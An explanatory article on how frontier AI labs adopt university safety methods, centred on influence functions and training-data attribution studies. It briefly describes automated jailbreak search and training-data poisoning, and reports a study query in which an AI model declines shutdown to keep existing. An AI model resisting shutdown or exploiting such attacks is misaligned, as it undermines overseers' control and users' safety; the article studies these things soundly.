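# How university machine learning safety methods are adopted and scaled by frontier AI developers

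## What does it mean for a frontier lab to adopt a university safety method?

A frontier lab, or frontier developer, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These companies employ safety researchers, but some of the methods those researchers use or study began at universities. One example is influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. Another is the automated search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. University researchers also worked on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They worked on unlearning, which removes specified knowledge from a trained model, and on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents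 in the training data to change how the model behaves.

A lab that has "adopted" one of these methods may have published a single paper on it, or it may run the method on every message its customers send. Telling such cases apart takes some background on how language models work and on what a company has that a university usually lacks.

### Models and how developers train them

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the probability of the next token, given the *n* tokens before it, as *p*(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, their paper on automated jailbreaks. To produce an answer, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

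The probabilities come from a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a network as layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength called a weight. The weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have many billions of parameters.

When a network processes text, each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Parameters stay fixed between requests, but activations change with the input, so a researcher who can read them can look for a pattern that accompanies, say, questions about weapons. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input.

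Training begins with near-random parameters. The network predicts the next token in a piece of real text, and a formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction was. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. If the gradient for one parameter is 0.3, raising that parameter by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.003, so the algorithm lowers it slightly. It adjusts all the parameters at once, on one batch of text after another.

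Gradients are also used outside training. Influence functions use them to link a model's output to particular training examples, and Zou and colleagues' jailbreak search uses them to choose which tokens to try next. Both calculations require the model's parameters.

Developers train a model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet at following instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers, that the developer has chosen for a purpose.

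In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises outputs it does not. The reward can come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where one exists, as in mathematics and programming. Beyond language models, reinforcement learning also trains agents that act in an environment to collect reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that play arcade-style video games.

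A product such as ChatGPT combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and other software. This software may include a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for prohibited content. A developer can therefore apply a safety method to the main model or to the software around it. Unlearning changes the main model's parameters, whereas engineers can retrain or replace a safeguard classifier without changing them.

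### What a lab has that a university lacks

The most obvious difference is compute, the supply of chips for training and running models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units at a time. Four are enough to run experiments on a small language model but far too few to pretrain a large one.

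University groups therefore tend to show that an effect occurs in a small model and leave open whether it also occurs in a large one. Zou and colleagues optimized their attack on openly available models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), published the same year, covered models of up to 52 billion parameters and noted that even these were far smaller than the state of the art.

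Chips are scarce inside the companies as well, so a university researcher who takes a job at a lab still has to compete for them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab in which customers, research on stronger models and safety research all compete for the same hardware. Its reference case assumes that safety research gets 5 percent of that hardware, a figure that was not measured at any company.

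Outside researchers also need access to the models, which more chips would not provide. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Others let outsiders use their models only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. An outsider with API access can send text and read the reply, but cannot compute gradients through the model or read its activations, and so cannot run most of the methods above on it.

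Academic access programs only partly help. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, catalogued ten such programs, six of them run by OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly offer seats and credits. These let researchers use a finished model but don't give them its parameters, let alone its training data. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same problem for the field as a whole, arguing that advances in AI increasingly depend on proprietary data and compute that universities cannot get on comparable terms.

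Labs also have live users. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists what only the companies have from building and running these products: logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms behind fine-tuning, and the results of internal evaluations. A university group can write a few hundred harmful requests and measure how many get through a safeguard, but it cannot easily find out what people trying to defeat the safeguard actually type, or how often the safeguard blocks a nurse with an ordinary question about dosage. The lab can find out both, and it also has to deal with the consequences when a method that looked good in a paper annoys paying customers.

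Finally, a professor can generally decide what to submit for publication and when, but at a company that decision belongs partly to management. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a six-month embargo on certain DeepMind papers and a rule that researchers obtain several approvals before publishing. The Financial Times based its account on interviews with current and former staff, who numbered seven according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

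Outsiders who work with a lab's private material can face similar limits. Reuters reported in October 2026, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what external evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

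University researchers don't publish everything. Zou and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed sensitive and export-controlled material from their public test of hazardous knowledge. These researchers chose what to hold back because of the harm it might do, while a company also has commercial reasons to withhold material.

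### Four degrees of uptake

These differences explain why a lab can rarely use a university method as is. They also suggest a way to describe how far a method has been adopted. The four degrees below are this reference's own classification, not an industry standard.

- Studied at lab scale: the lab's researchers test the method on large models, usually for a paper.
- Used internally on a model: staff apply it to a model that the company is developing or already runs, and the results can affect what they do with that model.
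- Reported in a system card: the company describes the method, or results from it, in the document it publishes with a model to report safety tests and safeguards.
- Running in a deployed product: the method operates on live traffic, or has changed the model that customers use.

Suppose a university group wants to detect when a model makes up a reference to a scientific article. Using its four chips, the group trains a linear probe on the activations of an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Researchers at a lab read the paper, repeat the experiment on a much larger model of their own and publish the results. At this point, the lab has studied the method at lab scale.

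Some months later, the team that trains the company's next model starts running the probe on every new version to catch training changes that make invented references more common. This use is internal, and nobody outside the company needs to know about it. When the company releases the model, its system card gives the rate of invented references that the probe detected. Later, engineers build the probe into the chat product, where it checks each answer and places a warning beside doubtful references. By then they have retrained it for a different model, decided how many false warnings users will tolerate and made it fast enough to keep up with the text. Little or none of the original code is likely to survive, so the university's contribution is the idea and some evidence that it was worth trying.

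Methods do not have to pass through these degrees in order. A lab can put a method into a product without mentioning it in a system card, and many methods will stop at a single paper. A higher degree means a more thorough commitment by the lab, not necessarily a better method.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that outsiders know little about how companies build, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced systems, especially those that stay inside the company. Internal use is therefore the hardest degree of adoption to confirm or rule out. If the public record contains only a research paper, "studied at lab scale" is the minimum degree of adoption, and the lab may have gone further.

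The scale also fits some of the five cases better than others. Unlearning is a method that a lab can install, but goal misgeneralization (a way for training to go wrong), data poisoning and jailbreaks are problems. For these, a lab can adopt a test or a defence, or the research may just give it a reason to train its models differently. That influence may matter a great deal and still be very hard to trace.

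### Who counts as academic

The work at the start of this process is only loosely "academic." Of the four papers that serve as starting points for influence functions, goal misgeneralization, automated jailbreaks and unlearning, only *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) has only university authors, both from Stanford. Its underlying technique came from an older literature in statistics.

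The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards. The first organisation on its author list is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which reports in its *AI Safety Newsletter #32* that it created the benchmark in partnership with the company Scale AI. The paper lists 23 institutions, of which 16 are universities or university-level institutes. The others include xAI, which trains large models. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, a sum many university groups would struggle to find for a set of test questions.

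The jailbreak paper is even harder to classify because two of its six authors worked at Google DeepMind. The goal misgeneralization paper also had one author at DeepMind. It makes limited sense to ask how an idea travelled from a university to a company if people at the company helped write the paper. University researchers also contribute to company papers. Grosse and colleagues published under Anthropic's name, but the paper lists its three core research contributors as members of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

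It is more useful to distinguish work that needed a frontier lab's private models, data or chips from work that did not. All four starting papers count as outside work by that test, regardless of who employed their authors. Data poisoning has no single founding paper, but an early university example comes from Koh and Liang, who also used influence functions to design altered training images meant to change a network's predictions.

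| Case | Year | Institutions | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (Koh and Liang) | 2017 | Stanford University | Which training examples are most responsible for a given prediction? |
| Goal misgeneralization (Langosco and colleagues) | 2022 | Cambridge, Tübingen, Edinburgh, DeepMind | Can an agent keep its skills in a new setting and yet pursue the wrong goal? |
| Optimized jailbreaks (Zou and colleagues) | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety, Bosch Center for AI, Google DeepMind | Can an automated search find inputs that defeat a model's training to refuse? |
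| Hazardous-knowledge unlearning (Li and colleagues) | 2024 | Center for AI Safety, UC Berkeley, MIT, SecureBio, Scale AI and 18 others | How can researchers measure hazardous knowledge with a public test, and remove it from a model? |
| Data poisoning (early example: Koh and Liang) | 2017 | Stanford University | Can someone who tampers with training data control what the model does later? |

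## How were influence functions made to work on large language models?

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted result. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had tried before had 300 million. They did this by replacing the central matrix in the formula with one that takes much less computation to invert, and by using each search of the training data to answer many questions. They also relied on a narrower account of what the estimates mean, which two of them, Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse, had published with other colleagues a year earlier.

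### Deriving the formula

Influence functions use a trained model to estimate how its behavior would change if a training example were removed. They are one method of training-data attribution, which traces a model's behavior to its training examples. Measuring the effect directly requires removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the results. For a large language model, this would mean repeating pretraining for every document of interest.

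Suppose a developer trains a model on *N* examples, z₁ to z_N, by finding the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss *L*. Now add another example, zₘ, with a weight ε:

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(zᵢ, θ) + ε *L*(zₘ, θ)

When ε is 0, this is the original model. When ε is 1/*N*, the new example counts as much as each of the others. Setting ε to −1/*N* for an example already in the dataset removes it.

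At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε:

(1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*L*(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇*L*(zₘ, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε, then set ε to 0. The sum becomes *H* · dθ̂/dε, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The last term becomes ∇*L*(zₘ, θ̂). Rearranging gives the influence function:

dθ̂/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(zₘ, θ̂)

The gradient gives the direction in which the new example pushes the parameters. The Hessian describes how steeply the average loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian makes the predicted change smaller in directions where the other examples constrain the parameters more.

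Researchers usually care about a behavior rather than the parameters themselves. They choose a measurable quantity *f*(θ), such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and apply the chain rule:

influence of zₘ on *f* = −∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(zₘ, θ̂)

A one-parameter model illustrates how accurate this is. Fitting θ to the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the loss ½(θ − z)² gives their mean, 2. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so *H* = 1. If the number 8 is added, its gradient at θ = 2 is 2 − 8 = −6, so the formula gives a slope of 6. The new number has a weight of 1/3, so the predicted shift is 2 and the predicted mean is 4. The true mean of 1, 2, 3 and 8 is 3.5.

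The estimate is too high because it is first-order. It extends a straight line from ε = 0, while the true mean, 2 + 6ε/(1 + ε), flattens as ε grows. The error shrinks quickly with more data. If the original dataset had 1,000 numbers averaging 2, the predicted shift would be 0.006 and the true one about 0.005994. A pretraining corpus has millions of documents, so this error matters little there. The difficulty with neural networks is instead that the derivation assumes there is a single best θ and that training found it.

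### From robust statistics to neural networks

*Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) traces influence functions to Hampel (1974) and Cook (1979), in the branch of statistics that studies how well estimates hold up when some of the data are unusual or wrong. When Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017, one obstacle was the size of the Hessian, which has *p*² entries for a model with *p* parameters and takes on the order of *p*³ operations to invert.

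Koh and Liang needed only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, the gradient of the loss on the test example, so they approximated that product with an iterative method instead of computing the inverse. Each step multiplies the Hessian, or an estimate of it from sampled training examples, by a vector, which a computer can do without constructing the full matrix. They could then score any training example by taking the dot product of the final result with that example's gradient.

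They checked the estimates against actual retraining on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on 55,000 images. For a test image that the model had misclassified, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They ran a similar test on a small convolutional network, using 100 images.

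That network had only 2,600 parameters, as Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) pointed out in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They tested a range of other networks and compared influence functions' ranking of training examples with the ranking found by retraining. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical. On a small dataset of iris flowers, a shallow network reached 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but only 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making networks deeper also lowered it. These networks were small enough for the researchers to compute the exact Hessian, so errors from approximating it could not explain the poor results.

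Retraining is also an imperfect check on influence estimates. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, Basu and colleagues found that the retraining results were noisy. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) revisited these experiments to look for the cause of the fragility, and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence estimates. A low correlation with retraining may mean that the estimate is bad or that the comparison is flawed.

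### A different question

Two assumptions in the derivation fail for modern networks. The first is that only one setting of the parameters fits the data best. Suppose the small model above produced its output by adding two parameters, θ₁ + θ₂. Any pair that sums to 2 would fit the numbers 1, 2 and 3 equally well. The Hessian would be a two-by-two matrix of ones, which has no inverse, so the formula would give no answer. Large networks also have many equally good solutions.

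The second assumption is that training reached a minimum. Developers normally stop earlier, partly to save money and partly because training for too long can make a model fit its training data more closely but perform worse on new data. Away from a minimum, the loss may curve downward in some directions, and it isn't clear what the formula means.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and colleagues split the error of influence estimates into five parts and found that most of it came from these two problems. They then looked for a quantity that the estimates do approximate well, and called it the proximal Bregman response function. It begins with the parameters θˢ that the developer ended up with, whether or not training had finished, and minimizes a new objective:

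(1/*N*) Σᵢ *D*(new output on zᵢ, old output on zᵢ) + ε *L*(zₘ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

*D* is the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved. With the squared loss used above, it is half the squared difference between the new output and the old one. The first term therefore penalizes changes to the model's outputs, the middle term rewards fitting the new example, and the last term penalizes changes to the parameters. The constant λ, called the damping, sets the strength of this last penalty.

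Differentiating as before gives a formula of the same shape:

dθˢ/dε = −(*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(zₘ, θˢ)

*G* is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is computed from a straight-line approximation of the network near its current parameters, and *I* is the identity matrix. *G* never has negative curvature, so adding λ to its diagonal guarantees an inverse. With a very small λ, the formula gives an answer in the two-parameter example, where the original formula failed. Adding the number 8 raises each parameter by about 1.

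Researchers had already been using the damped matrix as a practical fix. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the work of Bae and colleagues implies this fix gives the exact influence on a different object, rather than an approximation to the old one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the Bregman response as a remedy for the original method's poor performance in practice.

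The remedy changes what a user can conclude. Influence functions were originally meant to estimate how the model would have turned out if its developer had trained it on different data. With the remedy, they estimate how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it slightly to fit one more document while keeping everything else nearly fixed. Even a very accurate estimate of that change could miss effects from early in training, such as a document helping the model form a new internal mechanism. Grosse and colleagues said they expected to miss such effects, and they did not test how well the Bregman response captures the training process.

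### Making the matrix affordable

A Gauss-Newton matrix for all the parameters of a 52-billion-parameter model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang took from earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, avoids storing such a matrix but is slow. With ordinary numbers, the same method can find 1/0.5 without dividing. It starts with 1, then repeatedly multiplies by (1 − 0.5) and adds 1, giving 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. LiSSA does this with a matrix and a vector. Each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the whole procedure must be repeated for each query.

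Anthropic's team instead built a compact approximation of the matrix that they could invert once and reuse. They started from Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse had introduced in 2015 for training neural networks.

A hypothetical layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has one weight for every input-output pair, or 4 million weights, so its part of the matrix has 16 trillion entries. K-FAC ignores interactions between different layers and, within a layer, treats the incoming activations as statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. The layer's part of the matrix can then be built from two much smaller tables. Table *A*, 1,000 by 1,000, records how the inputs vary together, and table *S*, 4,000 by 4,000, does the same for the output gradients. The entry that links the weight from input *i* to output *j* with the weight from input *k*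 to output *l* is *A*ᵢₖ × *S*ⱼₗ. The two tables hold 17 million numbers, and inverting each of them separately is enough to invert the layer's part of the matrix.

The second assumption is crude. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, partly corrects for it. The two tables define a set of directions in parameter space, one for each weight in the layer. K-FAC calculates the curvature along each direction by multiplying a number from *A* by a number from *S*. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one from the gradients, which adds 4 million numbers for this layer. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value.

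| Method, for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs | Numbers stored | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for the layer | 16 trillion | 64 terabytes |
| K-FAC | 17 million | 68 megabytes |
| EK-FAC | 21 million | 84 megabytes |
| EK-FAC with *A* and *S* each cut into two blocks | 12.5 million | 50 megabytes |

EK-FAC still needs more than five times as much memory as the layer's weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the team therefore split each table into two blocks and ignored the interactions between them. In a test on a smaller model, this shortcut changed the estimates only slightly.

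K-FAC also had to be adjusted for language models, because its original derivation assumed that each example passes through a layer once. In a language model, every token of a document passes through the same weights. The tokens are also related, since a document about chemistry mentions chemistry throughout. Grosse and colleagues computed the directions as if the tokens were independent, then measured the curvature using gradients summed over the whole sequence. They applied this only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a language model's parameters. They left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and acknowledged that this probably missed some influence.

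### Searching the training data

A query in this study is a prompt with a completion, and the measured quantity *f* is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Once the team had the compact matrix, processing each query took little compute, but they still needed the gradient of every training sequence they wanted to score. Computing these gradients for the whole corpus would cost about as much as pretraining the model, which was millions of dollars by the paper's estimate, and a naive search would repeat the computation for each query.

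One way the team saved a great deal of computation was to search fewer sequences. TF-IDF is a standard search technique that scores documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. The team used it to choose the 10,000 best-matching sequences for a query and computed gradients only for those. This biased the results toward sequences that shared words with the query. If a model learned to discuss being shut down from stories about people facing death, the filter might discard those stories before anyone measured their influence.

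The alternative, query batching, computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries before discarding it. This requires all the processed query gradients to fit in memory at once. The team compressed each one to a rank-32 approximation, which stores a large table of numbers as the product of two thin ones. In the made-up layer above, this replaces 4 million numbers with 32 × (1,000 + 4,000) = 160,000, a 25-fold reduction. Compression let the team hold hundreds of queries in memory and caused negligible error in the final estimates. They used query batching to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. That was a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some sequences more influential than those they reported.

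Much of the mathematics was therefore public before Anthropic's project began. The team adapted EK-FAC to influence functions and language models, devised query batching, and ran the resulting method on private models and their pretraining data. A university group could have done all but the last of these.

### What Anthropic's study found

The study covered four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The researchers first validated the method on small networks trained on standard regression and image datasets, where they could compute the Bregman response accurately. They compared this response with influence estimates for 500 training examples at a time. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients, which leaves out the matrix.

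The 810-million-parameter language model showed the same pattern. For a query completing the sentence "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", 36 of the 50 sequences that EK-FAC ranked most influential contained relevant keywords, compared with 10 of 50 for the dot product. The researchers did not run this validation on the three larger models, and they did not use retraining to check the estimates for language models of any size.

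For most queries, the highest influence scores among training sequences roughly followed a power law, meaning that very influential sequences are rare, but more common than they would be under a bell curve. A statistical test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries examined. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

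Even the top sequences had small effects individually. An influence of 1 means that adding one copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence reached 1 for any of the eight queries, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The researchers concluded that the model had learned these completions from many documents together. They also checked that the method could detect copying. For six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, the top results always contained the passage itself.

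The most influential training sequences changed with model size. In one query, an AI assistant declines to be shut down, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences merely shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing" in an article about Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew prepare to leave the computer Hal behind, and the second described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In the smallest model, the English sequences that influenced this query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but this cross-language influence was stronger in larger models.

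Safety researchers care whether an assistant that talks about self-preservation is planning or imitating. Grosse and colleagues thought their results favored imitation, since the most influential training sequences were stories and articles about similar behavior, and none were about complex plans. They called this weak evidence because, if a model had learned to plan from a very large number of documents, no single one would stand out.

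The study also found a surprising limitation: influence depended heavily on word order. The researchers wrote artificial training sequences about invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff," and measured their influence on a query asking the model to complete the same statement. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the phrase about the presidency made no further difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone. Order had a similar effect in translation. In one case, putting the Mandarin text before the English instead of after it reduced the influence on an English-to-Mandarin query from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

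The researchers suggested that a network's lower layers handle words it has already read and its upper layers handle words it is about to predict, so learning in one does not update the other. They cautioned that the experiment measures influence near the final parameters, and that full training might connect the two orders in ways the method can't detect.

These results come from pretrained models, so they help explain how a model became able, before fine-tuning, to produce a response, but not why the finished assistant produces that response rather than another.

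### Google DeepMind's search of a whole corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of partial search in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, searched every passage used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model, without filtering them first. The corpus was the English part of C4, a collection of web text, and contained over 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, where the first author, also at the University of California, San Diego, was a student researcher.

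TrackStar makes a different trade from Anthropic's method. Anthropic compressed the queries and had to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of them. TrackStar compresses the training gradients and saves them, so that researchers can add queries at any time. It processes each passage as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage, for all parameters except the token embeddings.
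2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training software already tracks, so that a few unusually large entries don't dominate.
3. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix.
4. Apply a curvature correction that gives less weight to whatever the test queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
5. Scale the result to length 1.

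It does the same to the query, and the influence score is the dot product of the two results. The saved gradients for the corpus took up 87 terabytes.

The final scaling step matters because long passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise crowd out relevant ones. Methods that work in small tests can fail badly at this scale. The researchers reimplemented an earlier method, TRAK, and measured how high it ranked a sentence stating a given fact. A score of 1 means the sentence always ranked first. TRAK scored 0.401 when choosing from about 300 candidate sentences, but 0.001 when searching 19.6 million. The researchers attributed this failure mostly to TRAK's lack of the scaling step and its choice of gradient.

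The main experiment used 5,415 factual queries, such as which country Carleton College is in. It compared TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search, and Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning. Neither BM25 nor Gecko uses the language model being studied. The researchers measured how well each method found passages that state the fact. They also took the top ten passages from each method, trained the finished model for one extra step on each passage separately, and recorded the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

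| Method | Rank score for passages stating the fact | Queries with such a passage in the top ten | Change in probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact, but the documents TrackStar found were more than twice as effective at making the model express it. In a smaller experiment with Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labeled in advance as stating the fact had less effect than those TrackStar retrieved (+0.52% versus +0.90%).

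The test somewhat favors TrackStar because the single extra training step follows a gradient computed at the model's final parameters, and TrackStar chooses passages using gradients at those same parameters. Retraining without the passages would be a more independent check, but it was impractical at this scale. The result is therefore good evidence about what would change the finished model, but weaker evidence about where the model originally learned the fact.

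Many of the influential passages seem to support a guess. When asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. Chang and colleagues suggested that the model may rely on associations between names and nationalities when it lacks information about the person. Other passages supply one step of an inference, such as a passage saying that a writer was born in Amsterdam, which supports the answer that his native language was Dutch. Some are irrelevant, such as the advertisement for a comedy podcast that ranked first when the model was asked which city Cadillac was founded in.

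The overlap between influential passages and passages that state the fact grew as models became larger and trained for longer, but it fell for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 mentions in the corpus. The researchers attributed the drop partly to badly formed queries and partly to timing, since a model may learn a very common fact early in training, and by the end the passages that taught it leave little gradient to measure.

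## Is training-data attribution accurate enough for safety work, and do labs use it?

When a safety team finds a flaw in a model's behavior, influence scores are better at identifying which training examples to change than at predicting how much the change would help. In 2026 studies, high-scoring examples were usually relevant to the behavior, but deleting them often achieved little more than deleting random ones. Newer methods either are much more accurate or need much less compute, but none has passed a retraining test on a frontier model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both studied attribution at lab scale, but their papers don't establish that either company relies on it when preparing a model for release.

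### Testing a score by retraining

Suppose an assistant sometimes invents legal citations, and an attribution method flags 1,000 of its 40,000 fine-tuning examples as the likely cause. Researchers can delete those examples, give them more weight, or rewrite the responses but not the users' questions. They then retrain the model from the same starting point and count the invented citations.

They also need to make the same change to 1,000 random examples and retrain again. Otherwise they can't tell whether the attribution method identified influential examples or whether changing any 1,000 would have had the same effect.

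Another test, the linear datamodeling score, checks the scores of ordinary examples as well as the highest ones. Researchers delete many different random subsets of the training data, retraining the model after each deletion. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the effect by adding up the scores of the deleted examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than guessing.

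Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Bergson* on GPT-2, a small 2019 language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and checked the predictions for 50 test passages. EK-FAC, the approximation behind Anthropic's influence study, scored 0.257. DeepMind's TrackStar, which compresses gradients heavily to save space, scored 0.184.

These scores are low, although EK-FAC estimates the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model, not of retraining. But a developer deciding whether to remove data needs to know the effect of retraining, and on this evidence EK-FAC predicts that poorly.

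### What happened when researchers changed the flagged examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared all three interventions on the same examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise, in four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen abstention ("helpful") and those that should most weaken it ("harmful"). In the main experiments, they changed 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data and retrained the models.

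Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction, and trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses worked much better. It made the models abstain more often or less often, as intended, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives its scores on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak attempts. Higher scores are safer, and the model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.792.

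| Change to the examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples and deleting the "harmful" ones should each have raised the score, but both lowered it slightly. Rewriting examples to encourage refusal did raise it, and by more for the flagged examples than for random ones. The bottom row is weaker evidence for attribution, since rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the "helpful" ones. On another benchmark, HarmBench, the choice of examples mattered more (0.416 for the "helpful" examples and 0.631 for random ones).

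Rewriting the "helpful" examples to encourage refusal improved safety but lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

Rewriting examples doesn't directly test the influence formula, because the formula predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, and a rewritten example has a different gradient. The experiment supports a more modest use of the scores, which is finding examples worth editing. The scores mostly failed to predict the effects of deleting and reweighting examples, which is what the formula is for.

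Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether the training examples that attribution scores highly contain what the model supposedly learned from them. They trained one model with the text containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern and another without it. This let them confirm that the text had taught the model the fact or pattern before they checked whether attribution could find that text. In GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

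Deletion can disappoint partly because, when many documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. Its experiments included training 270 versions of a 67-million-parameter model with different groups of sentences removed. The paper states that even this validation does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

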